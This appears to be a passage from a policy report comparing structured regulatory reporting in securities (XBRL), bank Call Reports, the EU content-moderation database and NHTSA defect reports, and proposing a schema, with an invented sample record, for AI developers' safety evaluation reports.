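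The switch to Inline XBRL was also phased in, so researchers could compare companies that had switched with those that had not. According to the American Accounting Association's *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the iXBRL Adoption*, share prices reflected financial information faster at companies that had switched. Because the switch began in 2019, researchers have to separate its effects from those of the pandemic, much as studies of the original XBRL rule had to account for the financial crisis.

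### What companies did differently

For a regulator, it matters more whether tagging made companies report more honestly. *Does XBRL Adoption Constrain Earnings Management?* (Kim, Kim and Lim, 2019) compared the size of discretionary accruals, the part of a company's accruals that its business doesn't explain, before and after companies had to tag. The measure ignored sign, so a company that saved profit for later counted the same as one that inflated it. The size of discretionary accruals fell significantly after tagging became mandatory. Greater use of standard tags was associated with smaller discretionary accruals, but greater use of custom tags was not.

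The contrast between the two kinds of tag fits the idea that comparison deters manipulation, since custom tags are harder to compare. But companies partly choose their own mix of tags. A company with an unusual business will need more custom tags and may also have more accruals that a standard model can't explain, even if its managers are honest.

There are two further reasons for caution. Accruals may have been unusually hard to predict during the crisis and then settled down. Managers who stop adjusting accruals can also still raise this year's profit by cutting research or offering discounts, which an accrual model won't detect. Tagging also didn't stop the small adjustments that the SEC later punished. Interface rounded up its earnings in 2015, when every listed company had been tagging for years.

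*(i)XBRL Adoption and Earnings Management among Private Firms* reports a similar fall in Britain, with a larger effect at companies that didn't use one of the four biggest audit firms. But the companies had volunteered to file tagged accounts. A company that has already decided to improve its reporting may be more likely to volunteer, in which case the tags didn't cause the improvement.

Companies also disclosed more. In *The Impact of Investor Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, an early version of her 2019 paper, Blankespoor (2012) used software to count the numbers in the notes of 13,969 annual reports from 4,427 companies. She focused on 2010, when the largest companies first had to tag each number in their notes. The rule didn't require new disclosures, but these companies added about 135 numbers on average, or 7%.

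The early taggers in her sample were far larger than the other companies, with publicly held shares worth $18.9 billion on average, compared with $1 billion. The other companies' notes didn't grow significantly, so a general trend probably explains little of the increase. Two new accounting rules, on derivatives and on the value of financial instruments, are a more serious alternative explanation because large companies tend to hold more of both. But when she controlled for how often each company mentioned these subjects, the increase relative to other companies was still about 112 numbers.

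Some companies might also have typed zeros into blank cells to make their tables easier to tag, but leaving out zeros made little difference. The published version of the paper, *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (Blankespoor, 2019), compares the early taggers with matched companies and still finds an increase. More numbers aren't necessarily more informative, as Blankespoor acknowledged in the working paper, but companies at least didn't respond to tagging by hiding details.

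Dhole, Lobo and colleagues (2015) found in *Effects of the SEC's XBRL mandate on financial reporting comparability* that companies' financial statements became less comparable in the first years of tagging, and that companies using more custom tags had less comparable statements. The decline depended on how much freedom companies had in reporting an item. It appeared in selling, general and administrative expenses, a broad category that companies fill in different ways, but not in depreciation.

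It isn't obvious why tagging would make accounts less alike, since it doesn't change the accounting rules. Perhaps companies began to divide their expenses differently once they had to choose a tag for every line. A common list of labels didn't produce comparable figures by itself, at least not at first. AI developers design their own tests, which would give them more freedom than companies have in reporting expenses.

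### Outsiders or the SEC?

Blankespoor argues that companies disclosed more because tagging makes accounts easier to read, so they expect more people to read their accounts closely and compare them with competitors'. Expecting this scrutiny could also discourage companies from misreporting.

Suppose a manager would gain $1 million from a misleading figure and lose $10 million if someone noticed. The figure is worth the risk only if the chance of discovery is below 10%. If each careful reader has an independent 2% chance of noticing, three readers give about a 6% chance, and the manager goes ahead. If tagging makes filings so easy to read that ten people look, the chance rises to about 18%, and the manager is better off telling the truth. Extra readers have this effect only if the figure looks odd to someone reading the filing, so they don't help when the only evidence is in internal emails.

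Discretionary accruals may have fallen because managers feared scrutiny by analysts and journalists, or by the SEC. The evidence doesn't separate these explanations very well, because SEC staff received the tagged data at the same time as everyone else. Managers probably weren't responding to the SEC's accrual model in particular, which Lewis described in 2012, after the phase-in. But the SEC had said from the start that tags would help its own staff, so managers could have expected closer SEC scrutiny without knowing how the staff would analyze the data.

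The disclosure results are a little more informative about whether companies were responding to the SEC or to outside readers. In the working paper, companies with many analysts or institutional shareholders added about 90 numbers to their notes, while companies with fewer added about 180. If companies cared only about the SEC, the number of analysts shouldn't matter much. If they were responding to outside readers, those that professionals already studied closely would have less reason to change. But the SEC could also explain the gap if it had neglected companies with few analysts until tagging made them easier to check. In the published version, Blankespoor looked at which kinds of notes had grown and concluded that both regulators and other readers probably played a part.

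The difference would matter to an AI regulator because some of its data would be confidential. In California, only the state receives developers' summaries of the risks from internal use. Putting those summaries into data fields could help officials, but outside readers still couldn't see them.

### What companies and the SEC pay

Cost estimates vary partly because they cover different companies and different parts of the work. The SEC's June 2026 report collects the main estimates.

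| Source of the estimate | Companies covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Survey by the accountants' professional body, 2018 | 1,032 smaller companies | Median of $2,500 a year to outsource all tagging and filing |
| Nasdaq survey, 2018 | 139 Nasdaq-listed and other companies | Median of $7,500 per quarterly report |
| SEC, 2023 | Smaller filers | $1,500 to $5,000 a year for software or services |
| SEC, 2023 | Larger filers | $5,000 to $30,000 a year for software or services |
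| SEC staff, 2022 | The average company | 53 hours of employees' time per filing |
| XBRL US survey, 2025 | 26 companies | About 22 hours of employees' time |

The two 2018 surveys differ by more than they seem to, because the Nasdaq survey gives a cost per quarterly report and the other gives a cost per year. Companies file three quarterly reports a year, so the Nasdaq figure comes to $22,500 a year before counting the annual report. The SEC suggests that the Nasdaq survey included larger companies with longer and more complicated accounts. Both surveys came before Inline XBRL.

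The dispute over hours is harder to settle. XBRL US, which promotes the standard, got responses from only 26 companies. SEC staff kept their own estimate, partly because those companies might not be typical. But the staff's figure of 53 hours, lowered slightly from 56, is also an estimate.

For three quarterly reports and an annual one, the official figure works out to 212 hours a year, or more than five working weeks. SEC staff also estimated in 2018 that the average company paid outsiders $6,175 per filing. If an hour of an employee's time costs $100, the total is about $46,000 a year. At that rate, a small company that needs 22 hours per filing and pays the median $2,500 a year for outside help would spend about $11,000.

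Either sum is small for a large company, but a company with little revenue may well resent paying for tags if hardly anyone reads its accounts. In February 2016 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have exempted companies with less than $250 million in annual revenue from tagging for five years, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information Processing Costs and Corporate Tax Aggressiveness* (2016). The exemption would have covered roughly 60% of American public companies. The White House threatened to veto the bill, and small companies still have to tag.

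The case for exempting small companies has weakened over time. Their tagging costs fell by 45% between 2014 and 2017, according to a study the SEC cites, as companies gained experience and software improved. Small companies may also benefit most from tagging, since few analysts follow them and tagging makes them easier to analyze.

The SEC also has to pay to develop the dictionaries of tags, adapt EDGAR to receive and check the data, connect the data to its own software, publish the data and keep everything up to date. It doesn't give a total for these costs, but it says that adding a few tags to a form that already has some is generally quicker and cheaper than tagging a form from scratch.

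For AI reports, the burden would probably shift from the filers to the regulator. California's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and $46,000 is less than 0.01% of that. Structured safety reports might take more work than tagged accounts, but these developers could afford even ten times that amount. A state office would have to build its system for a handful of filers, while the SEC can spread its costs over thousands.

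### Was it worth it?

According to XBRL International's *SEC shares insights into impact of machine‑readable disclosures*, an earlier edition of the SEC's report once again found that the benefits outweighed the costs. The June 2026 edition describes the benefits and lists the costs, but it doesn't put a dollar value on the benefits or calculate whether they outweigh the costs.

The report also makes stronger claims than its sources support. It states that tagging has reduced the information gap between companies and investors, lowered the cost of raising money and, in some instances, reduced audit fees. Much of the research behind these claims is correlational. For example, one study it cites on the cost of raising money looked at companies that had volunteered to tag, which may have been better run to begin with. The report cites the less favourable findings by Blankespoor, Miller and White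 and by Dhole and colleagues only in footnotes, after the words "but see".

Some of the benefits are also small. *The effect of the SEC's XBRL mandate on audit report lags* (2018) found that auditors of the 1,500 companies in a major share index finished between 0.4% and 3.4% sooner after tagging began. For an audit report that takes 60 days, that is between six hours and two days.

*The Economic Impact of the XBRL Mandate* tried to weigh the benefits of tagging against its costs using share prices. It predicted American share prices from those in countries without a tagging requirement, and found that American prices did better than predicted when the mandate moved forward. Investors apparently expected to gain more than companies would spend. But any other good news for American companies on those dates would have had the same effect, and investors were judging a system that nobody had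 yet used at scale.

Together, the studies make a good case that professional investors used the tagged data and that companies disclosed more once their notes were easier to search. The case that tagging reduced earnings management is weaker because it relies on a noisy measure and data from a turbulent period. Tagging may have put private investors at a greater disadvantage at first. It costs the average company a few tens of thousands of dollars a year, so it doesn't have to prevent much misreporting to pay for itself, but none of these researchers measured how much investors lose to misreporting or whether tagging reduced those losses.

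## What did other regulators learn from collecting reports as data?

American bank regulators moved to XBRL in 2005, four years before the SEC required it, and had much cleaner data within a quarter. The European Union's database of content-moderation decisions and the American system for reporting vehicle defects have both worked less well, although companies also submit reports to them in fixed categories. Software could process the data in all three systems, but the regulators differed in how much freedom they gave companies in filling in the fields and in how they responded when an answer looked wrong.

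### Banks had to fix errors before filing

Every quarter, American banks file a Call Report that details their income, assets and debts. About 8,200 banks had to file one in 2005. Three federal agencies, which coordinate through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), use the reports to judge whether banks are healthy.

Under the old system, the agencies checked each report after it arrived. If a total was wrong or a figure looked odd next to earlier quarters, an analyst contacted the bank and typed in a correction or an explanation. The agencies also published their requirements as PDF, Word and Excel files, so companies that sold reporting software to banks had to convert the rules by hand.

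From October 2005, the agencies put the definitions and validation rules in an XBRL taxonomy that the banks' software could read, so the software could now run the regulators' checks before the bank sent anything. A bank whose figures didn't add up had to correct them before it could file. If a figure was right but outside the range the agencies expected, the bank could file it with a written explanation.

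The agencies published their results in FFIEC's *Improved Business Process Through XBRL* (2006):

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Data that met the agencies' requirements on arrival | 66% | 95% |
| Data that added up on arrival | 70% | 100% |
| First data received | Weeks after the quarter ended | Less than a day after |
| Banks per analyst | 450 to 500 | 550 to 600 |
| Analysts finished their work | 48 days after the quarter ended | 41 days after |

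The agencies were judging their own project after one quarter of use, and their paper ends by urging other organizations to adopt XBRL. The 100% figure follows from the system's design, because banks couldn't send reports that failed the arithmetic checks. Banks may have made as many mistakes as before but had to correct them before submitting. The rise from 66% to 95% isn't quite a like-for-like comparison, because banks couldn't attach explanations under the old system. An accurate but unusual figure probably counted as a problem until an analyst had contacted the bank.

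The agencies also switched every bank at once. Route Fifty's *Take it to the bank* (2006) quotes an FFIEC official explaining that the agencies couldn't ask banks to report twice for the same quarter. Without a side-by-side trial of the two systems, nobody can separate the effect of XBRL from the effect of checking reports before banks file them.

The early checks probably mattered more than the format. The SEC introduced the same format four years later but accepted filings whose figures didn't add up. Such errors were common at first even among the largest companies, whereas many of the 8,200 banks were small.

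The new system only slightly reduced the number of analysts needed to cover 8,200 banks, from about 17 at 475 banks each to about 14 at 575 each. An AI safety office with a handful of filers would save almost no staff time this way. It could still copy the early checks and the written explanations, so that developers answer the obvious questions before an official asks them.

### Platforms that contradict themselves

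The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms such as Facebook and TikTok to file a "statement of reasons" in a public database when they remove a post, suspend an account or otherwise restrict a user for breaking the law or the platform's terms. The European Commission opened this Transparency Database in September 2023. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU also publish regular transparency reports with totals for the same kinds of decisions.

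This is the closest existing case to safety reporting by AI developers. A few very large but dissimilar technology companies describe their own conduct in a field where they write most of the rules themselves. They describe it twice, so anyone can compare the two versions.

The database's schema specifies the fields in each record and their format. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) counted 33 fields about the decision and the content. Eight were always mandatory, 11 were mandatory in certain circumstances and eight were optional. The Commission's documentation didn't make clear whether the other six were mandatory.

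They then examined 131 million records from ten days in November 2023. Platforms must give the facts behind each decision in a field that holds up to 5,000 characters. Google Shopping entered the same standard paragraph in 99.5% of its records. In 98.5% of its records, TikTok used a single sentence, which disclosed only that it had acted on its own initiative. An optional field for a link to the relevant law or term was empty 99.9% of the time.

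A rule that rejects blank fields would accept all of Google Shopping's and TikTok's answers. The law requires "clear and specific" reasons, and Kaushal and colleagues question whether such generic text meets that standard. Software could look for identical answers across thousands of records, but a person would still have to decide whether a slightly reworded answer was any better.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, studied 353 million records that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. Most of the contradictions concerned automation:

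- X marked every decision in the database as made without automation. In its transparency report, it put the automated share at 74% of its actions on accounts and 37% of its actions on content.
- TikTok removed 95% of content automatically according to its database records, but 45% according to its report.
- Facebook and Instagram reported that they had removed 94% and 98% of content automatically. Neither marked a single decision in the database as fully automated.

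The Facebook and Instagram figures could both be right. Meta, which owns both platforms, classified most of its decisions in the database as partially rather than fully automated. This may be because Meta has people check how accurate its software is. Trujillo and colleagues disagree with that reading, since nobody at Meta takes part in the individual decisions. TikTok's two figures are harder to reconcile, though they cover periods that only partly overlap.

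Under the law, national authorities appoint "trusted flaggers", expert organizations whose complaints about illegal content get priority. Snapchat recorded hundreds of complaints from trusted flaggers before the authorities had appointed any, apparently because it already ran its own program with the same name and confused the two. AI developers could easily make the same mistake with a term like "external testing" if they already use it for something else.

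X had the most serious problems. Its transparency report listed about two million actions over 54 days, but X filed only 466,000 records in 100 days. According to those records, X acted on every item the day it appeared, used no automation, and 99.8% of the items were "synthetic media", such as AI-generated images. Yet X's transparency report was among the most detailed of the eight. In December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, partly over its content moderation.

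Some records looked wrong even without a second source to check them against. On October 5, 2023, YouTube recorded 732,000 decisions, more than six times its usual daily number. Almost all were about advertisements, and YouTube had marked them as made without automation.

### The catch-all category

Pinterest and LinkedIn described all the content they acted on as "other", and YouTube did so for 94%. A regulator couldn't tell from YouTube's records how many videos it had restricted.

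The Commission was partly to blame. Platforms often suspend a whole account rather than remove one post, but the schema had no value for accounts, so platforms had to choose "other" and type in a description. Each used its own wording, so the researchers couldn't reliably separate accounts from posts. In other cases, the platform was responsible. YouTube attached the keyword "other" to about 83% of its records and explained that it hadn't finished matching its own categories to the official ones.

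The "Other" category here works much like custom tags in XBRL. If most of a filer's answers fall under it, the regulator should find out whether the form lacks a category or the filer is avoiding one.

### What the common templates changed

Until 2025, each platform could design its own transparency report, so researchers had to compare the figures by hand. From July 2025, the Commission required all platforms to use the same machine-readable templates and changed the database's categories to match. The first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025.

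*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) used software to compare those reports with 630 million database records. It counted the actions that each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. The counts from the reports and the database should be about the same.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
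|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Different labels can explain some of this. Snapchat's database records include 1.76 million actions taken after someone notified it of illegal content, while its report gives fewer than 3,000. Snapchat may have labelled the same actions as taken on its own initiative in one place and as responses to notices in the other. But the two categories together come to only 2.4 million actions in the database, compared with 19.8 million in the report.

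The researchers also found many mistakes in the completed templates. YouTube gave a link to a PDF where it should have entered its number of users. TikTok used country codes for seven languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke down the accuracy of their moderation software by country, although the instructions called for a breakdown by language. X reported more moderators proficient in English than it had in total.

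Validation rules could have caught all of these, and Trujillo and colleagues recommend that the Commission require such checks before platforms publish. The database already rejects records that don't fit its schema, so it doesn't have formatting problems of this kind. But in other respects its data were generally less complete and less consistent than those in the reports, so checking format alone isn't enough.

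Other errors take outside knowledge to spot. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents, 8.5 million businesses and about 2 million foreign visitors a month. Even if all of them used YouTube, the total would be 28.5 million. YouTube also reported that its moderation software had a recall of 0.0015 for users' content and 0.9996 for advertisements. Recall is the share of violations that the software catches, so the first figure means it caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. YouTube probably calculated the two figures in different ways, but a regulator would have to ask the company to confirm this.

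The templates made contradictions much easier to find, but they didn't make the platforms agree on what the terms mean. Publicity also did little to correct the old problems. In the second half of 2025, two years after the first audit, Facebook and Instagram still hadn't marked any decision as fully automated, and X still marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated.

Trujillo and colleagues point out that such a comparison can't establish which of two figures is right, and that it misses anything a platform leaves out of both. The contradictions probably come from separate teams doing separate paperwork. That makes them worth looking for, but it also means that finding none doesn't prove much.

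### Twenty-four codes for 15,000 parts

Carmakers file early-warning reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, under a law that Congress passed in 2000. Every quarter they report how many customer complaints, warranty claims and similar records they have for each type of component. They also give details of every claim that involves a death or injury, and send copies of most technical reports by their own staff. The agency is supposed to use the data to find defects before many people get hurt.

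NHTSA didn't find the ignition switch defect in General Motors (GM) cars, though it received data about the problem as early as 2003. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM didn't begin its recall until February 2014. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* (2015) reports at least 124 deaths from the defect.

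*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2015) explains what had gone wrong at NHTSA, which is part of the department. Carmakers had 24 codes for classifying faults, while an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components. A faulty air bag part inside a seat could go under air bags, seats or the electrical system. When carmakers asked which code to use, NHTSA let them decide.

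In March 2005, GM sent in a report from an employee whose Chevrolet Cobalt had stalled on a highway after their knee hit the key holder. GM filed it under "Engine and Engine Cooling". Two years later another employee described the same problem in a Pontiac, and GM filed that report under "Electrical". GM filed a bulletin to dealers about the problem under "Steering", so anyone who counted faults by code would have seen three unrelated problems.

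The agency's own contractors also misclassified complaints. In 2003 a driver complained that a Saturn Ion's engine had cut out three times, twice at 65 miles an hour on a freeway, after the driver's knee touched the keys. The contractors recorded the complaint as a headlight switch fault.

The best chance to catch the defect came in 2007. GM had coded a fatal Cobalt crash as involving none of the listed components, but the file included a report by a Wisconsin state trooper, who had concluded that the ignition switch probably turned off and kept the air bags from deploying. The trooper had found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalt switches turning off on the road. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file that year, but neither noted the connection.

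That November, NHTSA officials considered whether to investigate air bag failures in the Cobalt and the Ion. One investigator argued against it because the two cars had about as many air bag complaints as similar models. This peer comparison, of the kind the SEC uses, was falsely reassuring because it left out drivers who had complained only that their engines had stopped. The officials declined to investigate and didn't record why. They asked a staff member to keep watching for similar crashes, but that person left in 2008 and nobody took over.

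### An honor system

NHTSA had the power to inspect carmakers' records but had never used it to check these reports. The head of its defects office told the auditors that it relied on an "honor system". Staff knew that some companies wrote "strange odor" to avoid classifying an incident as a fire.

NHTSA staff did sometimes notice contradictions. In late 2011 or early 2012, two employees called a carmaker because its early-warning data didn't match the deaths and injuries it had reported in connection with an air bag recall. The company never fully explained the difference, and NHTSA took no enforcement action. In October 2014, the company admitted that it had left out about 1,700 death and injury claims.

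The statistical screening was also poor. The agency ran several tests on the data but hadn't worked out what the results would look like if there were no defects, so it couldn't tell signs of a defect from random variation. Some of the staff who interpreted the results had no training in statistics. One test gave different results each time it was run on the same data. Its developer said this should not happen, but managers didn't see it as a problem.

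In 2012, GM started sending NHTSA most of its documents as .docx files, which weren't on the agency's list of accepted file types and which its software couldn't read. Of 13 later air bag reports that may have involved the ignition switch, staff read only one before the recall, and they didn't notice until afterwards that they had missed the rest. A simple check on submission would have rejected the first file and prompted GM to resend it.

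### What NHTSA has changed since

NHTSA began reorganizing its defects office in 2016. Each team of investigators now covers certain manufacturers instead of certain vehicle systems. This should help with a case like GM's, because one team would see the engine, electrical and steering reports together. The divisions that investigate defects and support that work grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021.

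A further audit by the inspector general's office, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), found that 26 of 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 had missed the agency's deadlines. Preliminary evaluations, which should take 120 days, had been open for 617 days on average. Those in a small sample from 2021 averaged 296 days, still more than twice the target. Staff are supposed to score potential defects to decide which to pursue first, but 41% of the records had no score.

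Despite the extra staff, NHTSA opened about as many preliminary evaluations a year as before. That number may understate the office's work, because carmakers often agree to a recall before a formal investigation starts.

NHTSA has also reconsidered what it collects. In *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023), it told Congress that individual claims and technical reports had been among the most useful data, while totals of complaints and technical reports had been the least useful and a heavy burden on carmakers. It proposed 24 changes, including more reporting of individual incidents, a standard schema for technical reports and revisions to overly broad codes.

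Auto Innovators, a trade group for carmakers, raised concerns about many of the proposals. In early 2025 NHTSA sought approval to continue the existing reporting unchanged for three years, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Seeks Comments on Defect Reporting Forms*. The agency estimated that this would take about 273 manufacturers a total of 51,327 hours a year, or roughly 190 hours each. Cars now have 25 codes, including some added for newer technology such as lane departure prevention.

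### Why the bank regulators did better

Bank regulators had the easiest reports to collect as data, because accountants largely agree on what a loan is and the agencies define every item in the Call Report. Such definitions, which content moderation lacks, leave a bank little choice about where to put a figure.

Regulators can still narrow the choices in a less settled field. The Commission could define a decision as fully automated if no person reviewed it before it took effect, which would settle how Meta should label its removals. NHTSA could have added a code for what happened, such as the engine stopping while the car was moving. GM's two reports about an employee's knee would then have been in the same category, even if nobody knew the cause. This would also suit AI incidents, since a developer may learn that a model got onto the internet well before learning how.

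NHTSA had better evidence for cross-checking than the Commission does, because the complaints and the trooper's report came from people outside GM, while both of the Commission's sources come from the platform. But outside evidence helps only if someone is responsible for acting on it. Bank analysts were already contacting banks about odd figures before XBRL, and the new system reduced the number of calls they had to make. NHTSA employees found a contradiction that pointed to some of the 1,700 missing claims, but they made one call and did not pursue it further.

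A small AI office would be especially vulnerable to this, because one resignation could leave several companies' reports unmonitored. It could reduce the risk by giving every open question a named official and a deadline, and by having a supervisor reassign an official's questions when they leave.

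## What would a structured AI safety report contain?

General Motors filed documents about one ignition switch defect under three different codes, and social media platforms chose "other" because the EU's form had no option for a suspended account. To avoid such problems, an AI regulator has to decide before the first filing what each record describes and how much choice developers have in filling it in. It could build on several formats for reporting AI tests that researchers have designed since 2025, and on one team's measurements of how much information is missing from published results.

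### Five kinds of record

A system card covers a model, its tests and its safeguards in one document. In a database these would be separate records, because they change at different times. A developer may test four versions of a model before releasing one, then add a safeguard two months later. A possible schema looks like this:

| Record | Numbers and dates | Categories | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
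| Model version | Training compute, release date | How people get access, such as an app or downloadable weights | What changed since the last version |
| Evaluation | Questions, attempts, settings, score, uncertainty | Task set, answer format, tools, safeguards on or off, who ran it | How the testers tried to get the model's best performance |
| Risk judgment | Score that would rule the danger out, days allowed for review | Type of danger, whether the model reached the threshold | Why the remaining risk is acceptable |
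| Safeguard | Share of test attacks blocked, start date | Type of safeguard, products it covers | How it works and where it is weak |
| Incident | Dates of the event, its discovery and the report | What happened, whether it involved internal use | What the developer knows about the cause |

Each record would have an identifier that other records can refer to. An incident record would name the model version, so software could find that version's tests and safeguards. This works only if everyone uses the same identifier for a given model. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a single model that different sources call "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

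Even a number may need a category beside it. A developer can measure or estimate training compute, and can include or exclude later fine-tuning, so the form needs a field for each choice.

Categories need written definitions. "Safeguards off" could mean that the developer switched off the filters around the model, or that it also tested a version without the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses to answer will score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even if it has that knowledge. The form should therefore have separate fields for filters and refusal training.

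The case for accepting a risk has to stay in prose. It might depend on how many people would attempt an attack, what they could do without the model, and how likely the filters are to stop them. A yes-or-no field for "risk acceptable" would be useless, because every developer that releases a model would answer yes. But the developer could link each claim in its argument to the evidence. The claim that "filters stop most attacks" would link to the record of the filter test, so a reader could check whether the test covered the released version.

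### A filled record

The company, the model and all the figures below are invented. The record describes one biology test and the entries linked to it.

| Field | Entry (invented) | Kind of entry | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | EV-0147 | Identifier | Public |
| Developer | Larkfield AI | Identifier | Public |
| Version tested | Larkfield-4, August 21 build | Link | Public |
| Version released | Larkfield-4, September 30 build | Link | Public |
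| Training compute | 4 × 10^26 operations, measured | Number and category | Regulator |
| Task set | Virus lab troubleshooting, version 2 | Category | Public |
| Questions | 200 | Number | Public |
| Attempts per question | 1 | Number | Public |
| Answer format | Select all correct answers | Category | Public |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, at most 32,000 tokens | Numbers | Public |
| Tools | Web search | Category | Public |
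| Filters / refusal training | Off / removed | Categories | Public |
| Questions answered correctly | 82 | Number | Public |
| Score | 41% | Number | Public |
| 95% confidence interval | 34% to 48% | Numbers | Public |
| Human experts' score | 36% | Number | Public |
| Run by | Developer | Category | Public |
| Score that would rule the danger out | Below 30%, set on June 1 | Number and date | Public |
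| Judgment | Threshold treated as reached | Category | Public |
| Safeguard added | SG-0031, filter on biology requests | Link | Public |
| Filter's known weaknesses | Two pages | Prose | Regulator |
| Related incidents | None | Link | Public |
| Example question | One, with the virus's name removed | Prose | Partly public |
| Why the remaining risk is acceptable | Four pages | Prose | Partly public |

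Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and tokens are the word fragments it reads and writes. A model that reaches its token limit before finishing its reasoning may fail questions it could otherwise have answered.

Three of the fields overlap on purpose. Software can divide 82 by 200 and check that the result is 41%.

The confidence interval allows for luck in which questions were on the test. With 200 questions, the margin is about 1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 / 200), or 7 percentage points either way. The experts' 36% is inside that range, so the test doesn't show that the model is better than the experts. But the whole range is above 30%, so Larkfield can't rule the danger out. A reader couldn't reach either conclusion from the 41% score alone.

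The number of tries can change the score more than the choice of model does. If Larkfield had allowed three tries at each question and counted any success, the same model could have scored about 79% (1 − 0.59³), assuming equally hard questions and independent tries.

The answer format made a similar difference in a real virology test in OpenAI's report on its o3 model, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). OpenAI asked for one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. When the test's creators asked for every correct answer, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format hid an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill.

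Leaving out the experts' score can also hide a danger. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology results with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with human scores. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

The date beside the 30% threshold shows whether Larkfield chose the threshold before seeing the result. The "run by" field needs more choices than "developer" and "independent", because a developer may pay an outside tester or ask the tester to change its assumptions, as Fulton Financial asked its valuation expert to do. Separate fields could record who ran the test, who paid for it and who saw the results before publication.

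### What the existing formats cover

The evaluation part of this schema mostly exists already. In February 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, launched Every Eval Ever, a common format for test results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) divides each record into five blocks: who produced the result, which model they tested and how they got access to it, the settings, the scores and, optionally, the model's answer to each question.

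The format also records the direction and range of each score's scale, because a score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. If a setting is unknown, the record marks it as missing instead of filling in a default. Contributors can't change a record after the database accepts it and have to file a correction or retraction instead. A regulator should probably copy this rule, since otherwise a developer could quietly replace an unfavorable figure.

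By May 2026 the database had results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, which are standard tests that people can run on many models. Software checks every record for required fields and correct formats before adding it.

Evaluation Cards, from the same coalition, draws on that database and adds information about the benchmarks. Its most useful idea for a regulator is a five-level address for every score. Take the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", a set of mathematics problems:

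| Level | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that combines several benchmarks, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | Part of the test | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | Scoring rule | Accuracy |

The address shows that the claim comes from one part of one version of MATH, though it sounds as if it covers all of it. A developer that reported "passed the biology tests" would similarly have to specify which questions it used and how it scored the answers.

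Neither format has a place for the developer's conclusions about risk. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, comes closer. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and wrote its 28 criteria. Besides the test and its scores, the criteria cover which threat the test is relevant to, what result would rule a capability in or out, and what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. They also cover whether people disagreed about the results and how long the developer allowed for interpreting them before release, which could be reported as a number of days.

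Most of the criteria aren't yet specific enough to be database fields. When Reed and two colleagues applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025, two of the researchers usually graded each test independently, and all three then met to settle disagreements. They still found that some of the grading was subjective. A report can meet the criterion "Describes the grading process" to different degrees, for example, so a form would have to break it into smaller questions, such as how many people graded the answers and how often they agreed.

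Their results suggest that developers could have filled in much more than they did. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partially by at least one of the three reports, so those were evidently feasible. But the best-documented tests in the o3 and Claude Opus 4 reports met only 11, and the best-documented in the Gemini report met five. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would prove the conclusion wrong.

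STREAM grades the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a thorough description of a bad test.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project from Evaluation Cards, proposes a one-page summary with space for risk assessments by outsiders. It also calls for developers to publish a procedure for challenging a claim, with a named team and a deadline for replies. Its sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has "N.A." in every field under safety tests and outside assessments.

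A government office could therefore borrow most of its evaluation fields, but it would have to design the records for thresholds, safeguards and incidents largely by itself, and developers differ most in those areas.

### What public results leave out

Reuel and colleagues applied Evaluation Cards to 101,955 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. These results included 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. For each combination, they checked a short list of settings needed to rerun the test.

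| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations lacking at least one basic setting | 48,698 of 50,461 (96.5%) |
| Combinations lacking the limit on answer length | 95.6% |
| Combinations lacking the temperature | 93.9% |
| Basic settings that developers gave, where both sides had reported | 0.0% |
| Basic settings that third parties gave for the same 180 model-benchmark pairs | 16.6% |
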